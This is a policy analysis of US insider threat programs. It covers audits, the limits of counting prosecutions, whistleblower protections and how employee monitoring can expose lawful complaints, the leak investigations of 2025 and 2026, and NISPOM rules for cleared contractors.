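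### What auditors have checked

Auditors can examine whole programs, including those with no public failure. GAO's *Insider Threats* (2015), the broadest early review of the Pentagon's effort, covered six of the department's components. All six had begun putting the Minimum Standards in place and training cleared employees to recognize insider threats.

GAO then compared the programs with a longer list of 25 key elements drawn from a White House report, Obama's order and other guidance, and the results were weaker. Only three of the six components had established a baseline of normal user activity. The Pentagon had told its components what the minimum was but had given them little guidance on going further. It also had not done the analysis of gaps in its program that the law required. GAO (2015) wrote in a blog post about the review that the department's efforts "didn't line up" with the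 25 elements, and it recommended better guidance and more information for the military services.

GAO chose which six components to review, so its findings can't be generalized to the whole department. They also date from when most programs were new. But later cases support GAO's distinction between meeting the minimum requirements and having a capable program. The CIA's development network complied with the agency's rules in the year Schulte stole its files. The Pentagon inspector general's 2016 audit found a similar gap at NSA.

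The inquiries after Schulte and Teixeira went deeper than GAO did, because investigators could work backward from a known loss and ask who could have stopped it at each step. Both found that people had noticed warning signs and not passed them on. However, each inquiry covers only one failure. Investigators who know the outcome will find warning signs, and they rarely look for employees who showed the same signs and did nothing wrong. For example, nobody can say how suspicious it is for an airman to read intelligence outside his job without knowing how many airmen have been seen doing so.

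Audits have also covered agencies outside the intelligence community. In the fall of 2026, the Social Security Administration's inspector general published an audit of the agency's insider threat program. Much of what an employee could steal there is personal data about ordinary Americans, which is sensitive but not classified, so the rule requiring user activity monitoring on classified networks would generally not cover it.

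None of this measures how often programs catch people, which GAO's elements were not designed to do.

### Why published cases cannot give a success rate

A detection rate is the number of insiders a program caught divided by the number it could have caught. Prosecutions give part of the top figure and almost nothing about the bottom one. Imagine two governments, each with 200 employees who at some point consider taking secrets:

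| Outcome | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Deterred | 150 | 0 |
| Caught early, with no public case | 43 | 0 |
| Prosecuted publicly | 7 | 7 |
| Never discovered | 0 | 193 |

Of two hypothetical agencies, A has an excellent insider threat program and B has a nearly useless one. Outsiders would see seven prosecutions at each, and every defendant would be someone deterrence had failed to stop.

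Many of an insider threat program's successes would never become public. If analysts at an agency's insider threat hub notice that an employee has copied files she does not need, the agency may take away her access, move her to another job, or help her with the debts that gave her a motive. It has little reason to announce this and several reasons not to, including her privacy. Even when an employee has committed a crime, prosecutors sometimes accept a lesser charge or bring none, because a trial could expose more secrets.

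The publicly known cases are also unrepresentative, because leaks to the press become visible when they are published, while a spy's employer tries to keep the theft hidden. Brinksman, Perez-Lugones and Courtney Williams, an Army veteran whom prosecutors in North Carolina charged in April 2026, all allegedly leaked to journalists. Counting such cases would make journalists look like the main recipients of stolen secrets. It would also make identifying the person responsible look easier than it is, because investigators had published text to match against their logs. For theft that never leads to publication, the CIA task force's remark that the agency might never have known is probably the best guide.

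Deterrence is the hardest of the four functions to observe. A little evidence comes from the indictment of Perez-Lugones, which alleges that on the day of his arrest he told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone started asking questions. If so, fear of getting caught led him to plan a pause, but it had not kept him from leaking for more than two months. The same fear might have kept someone else from leaking at all, but that person would not appear in court files.

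Researchers cannot compare agencies that have insider threat programs with similar agencies that do not, because Obama's 2011 order requires every agency with a classified network to have one. Comparing the years before and after the order also works poorly, because the number of people with clearances, the networks, and the government's willingness to prosecute leaks all changed. Better monitoring can also increase the number of known cases, so a rise in arrests could mean that more theft occurred or that a larger share of it was detected.

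Agencies extended monitoring to their networks at different times, some of them years apart, so a researcher with access to the records could compare incidents on networks that had monitoring with incidents on those that did not yet have it. No agency has published such a study. Agencies probably started with the networks they worried about most, which would bias the comparison, and they would also detect fewer incidents on the other networks because they were not monitoring them.

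Agencies could measure detection directly by staging thefts. An authorized tester would copy harmless marked files in a realistic way without the hub's analysts knowing, and the agency would record how often and how quickly the analysts noticed. If they caught 16 of 20 attempts, the estimated detection rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 58 to 92 percent. This would be more informative than counting arrests. However, the tests would cover only the kinds of theft the testers thought of, and analysts who learned that tests were under way might pay more attention than usual. The agency would also have to count the innocent employees its analysts investigated, because a hub could catch every tester by treating everyone as a suspect.

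## Lawful whistleblowing, privacy and misuse of the monitoring

A hub that treats everyone as a suspect will also investigate people who are lawfully reporting wrongdoing. For example, an NSA analyst might open files about a surveillance program outside her assignment, copy passages into a long message and send it to someone she has never written to before. She is leaking if the recipient is a journalist, but the law may protect her if it is the inspector general, who investigates misconduct within the agency. Monitoring software would record much the same activity in both cases.

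### Leaks, protected disclosures and dissent

A leak gives classified information to someone not entitled to it, whereas a protected disclosure reports wrongdoing through a channel that the law protects from reprisal. According to *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* (DeVine, 2024), intelligence workers may report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law, mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial danger to public health and safety. The law does not protect giving classified information to the press or a foreign government, however serious the wrongdoing.

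Dissent is disagreement with a policy or with management. An analyst who tells her supervisor that a lawful program is unwise breaks no rule, but whistleblower law does not protect her because it excludes policy disputes and personal grievances. Dissent is hard to distinguish from whistleblowing when an employee thinks a program is illegal but senior officials have approved it, as in Snowden's case. Under the statutes, an employee whose belief is reasonable can be protected even if she is wrong.

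The Whistleblower Protection Act protects most civil servants even when they disclose information publicly, unless the information is classified or a statute specifically prohibits its release, according to a whistleblower advocacy group's statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee published. Congress excluded intelligence employees from the act, so they depend on a separate and narrower set of laws.

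### What section 7(e) forbids

Under section 7(e) of Obama's 2011 order, the bodies and activities the order sets up "shall not seek to deter, detect, or mitigate" disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. The clause covers government employees and contractors.

The words "seek to" make the clause a rule about purpose. An agency would violate it by writing a trigger for emails to the inspector general, but probably not by recording such an email along with everything else the sender typed that day. The clause also covers only activities that the order directs, and agencies were already monitoring their networks for counterintelligence under other authority before 2011.

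Section 7(i) of the White House order gives nobody an enforceable right, so an employee could not sue for a breach of section 7(e) if a hub identified her using a trigger written to find whistleblowers. She would have to rely on the whistleblower statutes.

### Channels and remedies

Congress and the President built the protections in stages, usually in response to a gap in the previous ones.

| Year | What changed | What it left open |
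|---|---|---|
| 1998 | A statute gave intelligence employees and contractors a route to Congress through an inspector general | No specific protection from reprisal |
| 2010 | Congress created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community and barred reprisals for complaints to that office | Little detail on how to enforce the ban |
| 2012 | Presidential Policy Directive 19 barred reprisals that affect a person's job or clearance | Did not mention contractors; agency heads could reject findings |
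| 2014 | Congress put these protections into statute and added the intelligence committees as recipients | No lawsuits, and no job protection for contractor employees |
| 2018 | Congress protected contractor employees' jobs and clearances | Enforcement still rested with the President |
| 2022 | Congress barred threats of reprisal and let inspectors general alone decide what counts as an "urgent concern" | Agency heads kept the final word on remedies |

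Under the 1998 procedure for taking complaints to Congress, as amended, the analyst first brings an "urgent concern", such as a serious violation of law in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to report a credible complaint to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or reports it inaccurately, the analyst can go to the committees directly. She must first notify the agency head through the inspector general and follow the agency's directions on protecting classified material. The agency's leadership therefore learns of the complaint in either case.

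If a whistleblower's managers demote her, she can ask for a review. The inspector general decides whether the demotion was a reprisal and may recommend reversing it. Under the 2012 directive, the agency head must "carefully consider" the findings but does not have to accept them. She can then ask for an outside three-member panel chaired by the intelligence community's inspector general, who can decline to convene it. The panel has 180 days to finish, and the agency can reject its recommendation too. As DeVine notes, the 2014 clearance protections allow neither judicial review nor a private lawsuit.

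The reprisal law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community*, makes the President responsible for enforcement. It does not cover the FBI, which has its own whistleblower law, or certain confidential and policymaking positions. A note to the statute removes its protection from employees whom an agency fires under one of several national security powers. Two of these powers require only that the Director of National Intelligence or the CIA director determine that the firing is in the interest of the United States. The agency must notify the intelligence committees within 30 days.

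The law also protects contractor employees from reprisals requested by an agency official, unless the official has authority to give the order and the company has no discretion to refuse it. The *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2025* (2025) is a U.S. Senate bill aimed at reprisals ordered by federal employees, including those against defense contractors' staff. A committee sent an amended version to the full Senate in December 2025.

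Monitoring could also help an agency justify retaliation. An agency can defend taking away a whistleblower's clearance by showing that it would probably have done so without the disclosure. Most people would have at least one violation if every keystroke and file transfer were examined for several years. An agency that wanted to punish a complainant could search the records for a real violation, such as an unreported USB drive. The employee would then have to argue that the agency ignores the same violation in others, normally without access to their records.

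Just Security cites a GAO finding that the Pentagon's inspector general closed 1,094 of 1,197 whistleblower complaints (91 percent) without investigation between fiscal years 2013 and 2015, although the figure alone does not show how many deserved an investigation. *Appeal of John A. Reidy* (2014) says that Reidy took a reprisal complaint against the CIA to the intelligence community's inspector general in January 2014, and that two weeks later the office transferred it back to the CIA.

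### Can monitoring expose a whistleblower?

The central objection to monitoring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Monitoring can record everything an employee types on a work computer.
2. Employees with classified complaints write to inspectors general and Congress on those same computers.
3. The officials who see the results may include the people the complaint is about.
4. Monitoring can therefore expose lawful reports, and employees who know this may decide not to make them.

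The first premise accurately describes what the software can do, but agencies choose how much to record and about whom. Some of the alarm in 2014 came from a broader plan for continuous vetting of clearance holders, which is separate from user activity monitoring. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, described the plan to a Senate committee that February, saying the government needed to monitor clearance holders' electronic behavior "on the job as well as off the job".

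Secrecy rules make it hard to file a classified complaint without using a monitored computer. An employee cannot lawfully send one from a personal email account. The intelligence community's inspector general lists a separate website, email address and telephone number for secure use. An employee could call or visit instead of writing, which would leave less for the software to record, but would probably still open the supporting documents on a monitored computer.

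An incident at the CIA tests the third premise. On March 19, 2014, CIA security officers told the intelligence community's inspector general, Charles McCullough, about an inquiry that grew out of routine counterintelligence monitoring of government computers. They had obtained emails between congressional staff and Dan Meyer, the official in McCullough's office responsible for protecting whistleblowers. *Falsehood shames Clapper, Brennan and pledge to protect whistleblowers*, John Solomon's opinion column in The Hill, quotes McCullough's notice to Congress, in which he wrote that most of the emails concerned "pending and developing whistleblower complaints". CIA security put excerpts in a report that reached the agency's management. Solomon reports that, according to a second notice, the CIA's chiefs of security and counterintelligence received the report and officers briefed the director's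 deputy and chief of staff.

The government confirmed the core of this account when it declassified both notices, according to *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community Delivers Declassified Congressional Notifications* (Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, 2018). The quoted passages show that confidential complaints can pass from a monitoring system to senior managers even when no one set out to find whistleblowers. Because the passages do not name the targets of the complaints, they do not establish that an accused manager read about his accuser.

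Confidentiality law did not prevent this. An inspector general who receives a complaint generally may not reveal the employee's identity without consent, but DeVine points out that this duty binds only inspectors general. It does not restrict a monitoring analyst who comes across the same name in an email.

McCullough called the monitoring "lawful and justified" for counterintelligence purposes, but warned that it could have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowing. Just Security argued that the monitoring was probably illegal, citing a spending law that cuts off the salary of any official who "prohibits or prevents" a federal employee from communicating with Congress. The article dated that provision to nine months after McCullough's notices, but nearly identical language had appeared in appropriations laws since 1998. The wording is a bigger problem for the argument, because secretly reading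 an email does not obviously prevent anyone from sending it.

### The senators' letter and Clapper's reply

Three months after the CIA incident, Senators Wyden, a Democrat, and Grassley, a Republican, raised the objection in a letter to Clapper (Wyden and Grassley, 2014). They accepted that some clearance holders might need closer monitoring, but argued that routinely passing whistleblowers' messages to agency leaders would make confidential reporting impossible and lead some employees to stay silent or go public. They asked for rules to keep programs from singling out whistleblowers and to avoid collecting protected messages. Any protected message collected by accident, they wrote, should never reach an official it implicated.

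Clapper wrote in a July 25 reply that the government did not intend insider threat programs to pass on to an agency's leaders any protected disclosure that monitoring staff happened to come across. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office reported that Clapper had also pledged not to monitor legislative staff, which the senators found encouraging, and that some whistleblower safeguards were still being developed.

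Solomon called the pledge false because CIA managers had already received such material four months earlier. Read strictly, the pledge can be reconciled with that incident, because Clapper described an intention for insider threat programs and the CIA had collected the emails through counterintelligence monitoring. But McCullough had notified Clapper of the incident in March, so a reply limited to insider threat programs left out the most relevant example the government had. An employee whose complaint reached her managers would also suffer the same harm under either program.

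The senators could not discuss the example publicly until the notices were declassified, which Grassley said took him more than four years. The release came in November 2018, within two weeks of Grassley's request to a new inspector general, Michael Atkinson. Atkinson promised to work with Congress and the agencies to protect whistleblowers' confidentiality during counterintelligence monitoring. Meyer had already lost his job that March. Just Security reports that he was dismissed months after filing his own whistleblower complaint, which raises a suspicion of reprisal but does not prove it.

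The claim that monitoring deters whistleblowers has weaker support than the claim that it can expose them. Officials have sometimes given employees reason to worry. At a 2014 meeting about the FBI's insider threat program, FBI officials told Senator Grassley's staff that they would protect whistleblowers by "registering" them, and walked out when asked to explain. *Intelligence security initiatives have chilling effect on federal whistleblowers, critics say* quotes Grassley's response that registration would "clearly put a target on their backs". But no public data show how many employees stayed silent because of monitoring. A fall in complaints could mean either that employees were afraid or that agencies were behaving better.

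### The official safeguards

The government replies that lawyers and privacy officials help design each program. The National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to include whistleblower protection officials in the working group that sets up the program, and to have lawyers and privacy staff review the program's manuals. Triggers should be "rationally related to insider threat", and analysts should be trained to recognize their own biases. A lawyer who reviewed the list of triggers could reject one aimed at messages to Congress.

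These checks are better suited to preventing a deliberate hunt for whistleblowers than an accident like the one at the CIA, where someone came across the emails without a special trigger. They also depend on officials who work for the agency. The inspector general's office is in an especially awkward position, because the task force lists it among the offices that hold useful information about employees and should join the working group. An employee might reasonably hesitate to confide in an office that also helps run the insider threat program.

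An agency could go further and have its software discard messages to inspectors general and congressional committees. That would protect the finished email but not the keystrokes recorded while the employee drafted it. A spy could also exploit the exemption, for example by copying an inspector general on a message that carried stolen files. It might be better to record such messages but seal them, with an inspector general outside the agency holding the key. Monitoring staff could then ask to open one if they had other evidence of a crime. Analysts would still see that a sealed message existed and who had sent it, unless the agency hid those details too.

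### Privacy at a government workplace

The Constitution gives cleared employees limited protection from monitoring. In *O'Connor v. Ortega* (1987), the Supreme Court held that government employees keep their Fourth Amendment rights at work, but that an office's practices can reduce the privacy they can reasonably expect. The lead opinion allowed supervisors to search without a warrant for work-related reasons if the search was reasonable in its purpose and scope. In *United States v. Simons* (2000), a federal appeals court found that an employee of a CIA division had no legitimate expectation of privacy in the files he downloaded, because the division had announced that it would audit internet use.

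Under this reasoning, the login banner and the signed consent form provide much of the legal basis for monitoring, because telling employees that they will be monitored reduces their privacy rights. But employees consent only to the collection of data, and other laws still limit how the agency may use it. Agreeing to monitoring does not waive the protection against reprisal.

Even with employees' consent, using their health records may discourage them from seeking help. The task force suggests mental health records as a data source, and its diagram of a model program places the employee assistance office in the insider threat working group. There is a reasonable case for including that office, since it may be able to help someone before a crisis. But an employee who believes that seeing a counselor will raise her risk score may not go, and the program would then lose both the warning sign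 and the chance to help.

Agencies can also misuse concern for an employee's health to discredit her. The 2012 presidential directive bars managers from ordering psychiatric testing in reprisal. The 2014 statute's list of prohibited reprisals does not name psychiatric testing, but it does include significant changes in working conditions.

The law has a similar gap for insider threat inquiries. A separate statute for members of the armed forces prohibits a "retaliatory investigation" of someone who has made a protected communication. The statute for civilian intelligence employees and contractors does not mention investigations. A manager who asked the hub to look into a complainant could argue that an inquiry is not a personnel action, even if hub staff read a year of the complainant's messages.

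### Leak hunts in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has treated leaks and political bias in the intelligence agencies as related problems. In its August 2025 fact sheet on restructuring, ODNI wrote that leaks, "politicization, and weaponization of intelligence" plagued the agencies. It said that Gabbard, the director at the time, had removed former leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, for leaking classified information to reporters. The fact sheet gave no evidence for the accusation. It also assigned the National Counterintelligence and Security Center to oversee leak investigations. That center includes the National Insider Threat Task Force, so the group that wrote the insider threat standards is now in the same organization as the officials overseeing leak investigations.

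In April 2025 Gabbard created the Director's Initiatives Group to root out what she called the politicization of intelligence. Democrats and some intelligence insiders feared the group would weaken the agencies and bring them under President Trump's control, according to AP. Gabbard closed it in early 2026, saying she had always meant it to be temporary and that it had brought "a historic level of transparency". Her office classified the number and names of the officers who worked for the group. During her tenure the government revoked the clearances of dozens of current and former officials. AP also reported that in May 2025 she fired two top intelligence officials because she had determined they opposed Trump.

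Whistleblower law would not protect an official fired for dissent, such as opposing a president, unless the official had also made a protected disclosure. This is the main reason to worry about political misuse of monitoring. Section 7(e) forbids programs from looking for lawful whistleblowers, but it does not mention employees who merely disagree with the administration. The task force's rule that triggers must relate to insider threats would restrict searches for such employees if agency lawyers enforced it. None of the firings or revocations that AP described required user activity monitoring, but a searchable record of employees' chats would make it much easier to find people with unwelcome opinions.

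The Pentagon's 2026 search for the source of leaks began after news organizations published highly sensitive classified details about US stockpiles of advanced weapons. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reported that investigators gave polygraph tests to several dozen people over the summer, including some of the military's highest-ranking officials. Central Command officials and other combatant commanders were among those tested. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, put the number from the Joint Staff, which supports the country's top military officer, at about 50.

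Officials told CBS News that very few people had access to the stockpile figures, and one source said there was concern that someone might be working for a foreign intelligence service. These are ordinary grounds for a leak investigation. Senior officials routinely take polygraphs, but the sources called testing on this scale extremely rare. They said Trump was furious about the leaks. Schneid (2026) described the tests in *What the Pentagon's Sweeping Polygraph Hunt Has Revealed* as a sign of how far the department would go to stop unauthorized disclosures.

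Two sources told CBS News that nobody failed the questions about leaking to the media. That result is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose the test wrongly failed 5 percent of truthful people. The chance that 50 truthful people would all pass would be

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 percent. A clean result for a group of that size therefore suggests that the test rarely fails truthful people, perhaps because examiners set a lenient standard, and a lenient standard would also make it easier for a leaker to pass. Snowden had passed one before moving to Hawaii. Mass testing may still discourage leaks, but it could also discourage lawful contact with Congress if officers expect to face questions about whom they have spoken to.

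Remedies for reprisal are weakest when senior officials are responsible for it. An inspector general can help an analyst whose supervisor has demoted her, because the agency head may be willing to overrule the supervisor. But if the agency head ordered the demotion, that same person decides whether to accept the inspector general's findings, and the President is responsible for enforcing the law. Senior officials can also delay a complaint's delivery to Congress, as happened in 2019 with the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. The inspector general found it credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence consulted the White House, whose conduct it concerned, and did not send it to Congress within the required seven days. Congress received it several weeks after it was filed, once the White House had released its record of the call at issue.

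A pending bill would set a seven-day deadline for inspectors general to give security guidance to employees who intend to contact the intelligence committees, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Without a deadline, an agency can delay a complaint by not explaining how to transmit it safely. Agencies would also have to tell the committees when they refer a current or former intelligence employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, which could help Congress notice if the referrals concentrated on critics. The bill would also bar the Director of National Intelligence from any internal security functions. It is unclear how that would affect the counterintelligence center's role in overseeing leak investigations.

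## What the rules demand of cleared contractors, and what the government may see

Snowden worked for a contractor, and so did four of the seven people in the later cases. Companies that handle classified information must follow the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which has been a federal regulation since 2021 (Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations). Its requirements apply to a company once the government grants it a facility clearance.

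### How a company gets a facility clearance

A company cannot apply for its own clearance. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), a government contracting office or an already cleared company must sponsor it, and the work must require access to classified information. A sponsor can put a company forward during bidding if the company must see classified information to prepare its offer. A contract counts as classified if the work requires such access, even if the contract document is unclassified. A company that sells software to the Pentagon without seeing anything classified generally falls outside the rule, unless its staff would work where they could not avoid seeing or hearing classified information.

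A cognizant security agency, which oversees a contractor's security, makes the decision. The five such agencies are the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and ODNI. DCSA does this work for the Department of Defense and, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), for 35 other government agencies.

To be cleared, a company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States, and have a record of lawful conduct. It needs enough cleared employees to carry out the rule, and three of its officials must hold clearances. The agency can refuse any company it judges an unacceptable risk. It can also grant an interim clearance while investigations continue, or a limited one for a single, narrowly defined contract.

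A facility clearance belongs to an organization, not a building. If a company has several sites, its home office needs a clearance at least as high as any site's. But when a parent and a subsidiary are separate legal entities, the agency processes them separately and decides whether the parent needs a clearance at all. A large company may therefore be able to confine its classified work to a cleared subsidiary.

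A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to keep classified material on its premises, and another for each computer system that will process it. A site that holds classified material is called a possessing facility, and one whose employees see it only elsewhere, such as at a military base, is called a non-possessing facility.

The agency also reviews foreign ownership, control or influence. The company completes a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, and must update it when its circumstances change. One question covers agreements with foreign persons. In March 2026, contractors complained that this question was so broad that answering it took months of internal coordination over irrelevant commercial deals, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), which record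 discussions between agencies and industry.

Foreign investment does not automatically disqualify a company. The usual remedy depends on how much power the investor has:

- If the investor has too few votes to elect a director, the company's board may only need to pass a resolution certifying that the investor will have no access to classified information.
- If the investor is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, the company can sign a security control agreement and appoint at least one cleared outside director.
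- If the investor controls the company, a special security agreement can preserve its voice on the board but deny it a majority. The government may then have to make a further finding before the company can see top secret and other especially sensitive material.
- A controlling investor can instead hand its votes to cleared US citizens through a voting trust or proxy agreement, which leaves the company free to compete for any classified contract.

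In May 2026 the Pentagon proposed extending ownership reviews to unclassified contracts and subcontracts, with a $5 million threshold. The law firm Pillsbury cited an estimate that this would affect more than 37,000 entities, a nearly 20-fold expansion. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) explains that under the NISPOM, such reviews cover only companies that hold or seek a clearance. The proposal concerns ownership, so it would not by itself require the newly covered companies to run insider threat programs.

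### Cleared managers and excluded ones

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures*, the section of the NISPOM on how companies organize their security, assigns the work to named officials.

| Post | Duties |
|---|---|
| Senior management official (SMO) | Has ultimate authority over the facility, appoints the next two officials, and is accountable for security |
| Facility security officer (FSO) | Supervises the measures that protect classified information |
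| Insider threat program senior official (ITPSO) | Sets up and runs the insider threat program |
| Information system security manager (ISSM) | Oversees security for classified computer systems, if the company has its own |

All four must hold clearances, and the first three must be US citizens except in rare cases. The senior management official must stay fully informed about the facility's classified operations and cannot delegate accountability to a subordinate. These two requirements should prevent a company from appointing a figurehead.

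One person can hold several of these posts. At a ten-person company, the chief executive might both run the insider threat program and have the widest access to secrets. An employee who suspected the chief executive could use one of the hotlines that federal agencies run for reporting security problems, and the company must tell all its staff about them. A large corporate group can appoint one person to run a program for the whole group, but each cleared entity must make the appointment separately.

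The government also looks at other "key management personnel", including majority owners and anyone who can directly or indirectly influence the company's management or its classified work. The agency can require them to get clearances, or it can let the company formally exclude them from classified information.

To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution using wording from the rule and sends the agency a copy. The resolution names the person and declares that they do not need classified information, will not have it, and can be effectively kept away from it. It also declares that their position does not allow them to adversely affect how the company performs classified contracts. Another version excludes a manager only from secret or top secret material, for example if the manager has a lower clearance.

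Both declarations would be easy to make about a director who attends four meetings a year, but the declaration about power would be much harder to make about a founder who sets the budget and can replace the senior management official. The agency can refuse the exclusion, but the rule gives no test for how much influence is too much.

The facility security officer and the head of the insider threat program cannot be excluded. A new senior management official can be excluded temporarily while waiting for a clearance, if a cleared employee can cover the security duties. A company whose senior management official loses eligibility no longer meets a condition of its own clearance, so companies have a stake in the revocations of the past two years. At the March 2026 meeting, an industry representative said that contractors had received no formal guidance on the executive orders that removed clearances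 from former senior intelligence officials who sit on company boards.

### From a manual to a regulation

Contractors became subject to insider threat requirements on May 18, 2016, when the Pentagon published Change 2 to an earlier edition of the NISPOM. The *Industrial Security Letter* (2016) from the Defense Security Service, which later became part of DCSA, gave companies until November 30, 2016, to have a written plan and until May 17, 2017, to train cleared employees who already had access to classified information. The deadline for plans came more than five years after Obama's order and three months after the FBI arrested Harold Martin, a longtime contractor employee.

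The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program* (2018) revised the office's industrial security directive to incorporate the executive branch's insider threat policy and Minimum Standards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Insider threat program*, agencies that oversee contractors must now check that companies establish programs consistent with those standards.

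The Pentagon turned the manual into a regulation in December 2020. It took effect on February 24, 2021, and companies had six months to comply. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual* (2020) also required all cleared contractor staff to follow a government-wide directive on what cleared people must report about themselves, including its rules on foreign travel and contacts. An amendment in August 2021 gave defense contractors until August 2022 to start reporting foreign travel to the Pentagon.

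By mid-July 2026 the Pentagon had not amended the insider threat provisions, but it was preparing a new two-volume manual for the industrial security program. Industry representatives were drafting proposals to modernize the whole system under the name "NISP 2.0". DCSA publishes letters explaining how it applies the rule, and one of them, *Insider Threat* (2026), lets companies write their own insider threat training or use the agency's courses.

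### What the company's program has to do

The regulation describes the program in one sentence, which says a contractor must gather, integrate and report "relevant and available information" that points to a potential or actual insider threat, consistent with Obama's order and the executive branch standards. The agency that oversees the company provides the details.

Under the 2016 letter, a company needed a plan, suited to its size, for bringing together information from its personnel, security, computer security and legal staff. It had to look for anything relevant to the 13 guidelines officials use to decide on clearances, which cover matters such as debts, drug use, foreign ties and careless handling of secrets. A company with 12 employees could presumably do this in a monthly meeting.

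The rule's definition of an insider is narrower than the one for agencies. It covers only cleared contractor personnel, so the program need not include an uncleared engineer, even one with access to the company's most valuable trade secrets. Harm to the company's own information counts to the extent it affects the duty to protect classified information.

The definition also covers cleared employees' access to any company resource, including ordinary offices and networks. If a cleared engineer copied thousands of unclassified files the week before resigning, the program could reasonably treat this as a warning sign. A company may also choose to include uncleared staff, but it must keep clearance requests to the minimum its contracts require and may not build up a "cache" of employees cleared just in case.

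The people who run the program need training in much the same subjects as their counterparts in federal agencies. All other cleared employees take awareness training before they get access to classified information and every year afterward. In early 2026 DCSA approved a one-hour course that industry representatives had designed as an alternative to its own five-hour course.

At least once a year, the company must inspect its own security, including the insider threat program, and write a report for DCSA to examine at its next review. The senior management official then certifies in writing that the inspection took place, that other key managers know the results, and that the company has corrected any problems. The certification makes it harder for a senior executive to claim ignorance, but the company is still assessing itself, and self-assessment proved unreliable at NSA after Snowden.

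DCSA checks whether programs meet the minimum requirements. It has also been working on a way to judge their maturity, according to its *Insider Threat* web page. The method would cover five areas: management, awareness training, access to information, user activity monitoring, and how the program analyzes and responds to what it finds.

### Who has to monitor computer use

Under section 117.18 of the rule, a company's security program for computer systems that handle classified information must include policies and procedures for key parts of its insider threat program. The rule's examples include "User activity monitoring network activity, either automated or manual" and protecting the resulting logs. Everyone who uses the systems must be "subject to monitoring of their activity on any classified network" and understand that the company or the government can use the results against them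 in criminal, security or administrative proceedings.

A company could argue, though weakly, that monitoring is only an example of what its policies might cover, because the loosely drafted list that mentions it follows the words "such as." The same section requires companies to build the minimum insider threat standards into their protective measures, and those standards call for monitoring on classified networks. The Pentagon's 2024 instruction on its insider threat program also extends monitoring to contractors' authorized classified systems.

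The rule is less demanding about what the company must record. It does not mention keystrokes or screenshots, and "manual" monitoring could mean an employee reading through logs. In practice, what a company records depends largely on the security controls DCSA requires before it authorizes a system. Under the 2016 letter, contractors likewise had to install the controls the government gave them.

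Companies must restrict access to automated monitoring logs to privileged users, a rule that fits poorly with the lessons of the Snowden case. The restriction keeps the logs from curious colleagues, but privileged users include system administrators, and the National Insider Threat Task Force advises agencies to keep their monitoring plans from such staff.

The clearest official account of which companies must monitor comes from the NRC, which oversees nuclear licensees with access to secrets. NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees* lists five requirements:

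1. Appoint a senior official to run the program.
2. Inspect the program every year.
3. Train cleared staff.
4. Report any insider threat to the NRC.
5. Monitor user activity on any classified computer system.

Possessing facilities must meet all five requirements. Non-possessing facilities are exempt from monitoring, because they presumably have no classified computer system to monitor.

The NRC's guidance binds only the companies it oversees, but the NISPOM's text leads to the same result for DCSA's contractors. Section 117.18 applies to systems that handle classified information, so it does not apply to a company without such a system. It also would not apply to a facility that holds classified information only on paper.

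A hypothetical company has 2,000 employees, 300 of whom hold clearances. Sixty of those work part of the week on a classified network in a locked room at headquarters. The other 240 see classified information only at a military base.

The insider threat program must cover all 300 cleared employees. The company must monitor what the 60 do on the classified network, but the rule does not require it to record what they do on their ordinary laptops. Whoever runs the network at the base monitors the 240 who work there. Neither duty covers the remaining 1,700 employees. If the company closed the locked room, it would no longer have to monitor anyone, but it would still need a program for its cleared staff.

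New technology may blur the distinction. Congress has authorized a pilot program in which small contractors and universities can do classified work on a service provider's systems without building their own cleared facilities. An employee could use a classified network every day while the employer stored no classified information. The employer and the provider would need to agree on who monitors whom, as agencies already must when one uses another's network.

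In March 2026, DCSA counted about 4,550 active classified systems under its oversight at contractors, after removing duplicate entries from its records. Authorizing a system took 64 days on average.

### What the government learns about employees

A company must report "adverse information" about any cleared employee to the agency that oversees it. The term covers anything that reflects badly on the person's integrity or character, suggests that they might not protect secrets, or indicates that they are an insider threat. If an engineer told her manager that she could not pay her debts, the company would probably have to report it if she was cleared, but not otherwise.

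The company must not report rumor or innuendo. Its duty to report continues after an employee leaves, and covers people who keep their eligibility without currently using it. Under a 1967 appeals court decision, *Becker v. Philco*, an employee may be unable to sue the company for defamation over a report that the rule requires. The company therefore takes little legal risk in reporting doubtful information, and could endanger its clearance by withholding it.

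Companies must also report suspicious contacts, such as a stranger trying to get secrets from an employee, and changes in an employee's name, citizenship or employment. If a cleared employee no longer wants access to classified information, the company must report this and the employee's reason. Someone who left a weapons project on grounds of conscience could therefore have that explanation placed in a government record. The rule does not treat a wish to give up access as misconduct.

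When a company loses classified information, its final report must include the full name and Social Security number of the person mainly responsible, any earlier losses that person caused, and any discipline the company imposed. Companies must also track security violations to spot patterns of carelessness. They must report possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or "subversive activities" at any of their locations to the FBI. That duty is not limited to cleared staff.

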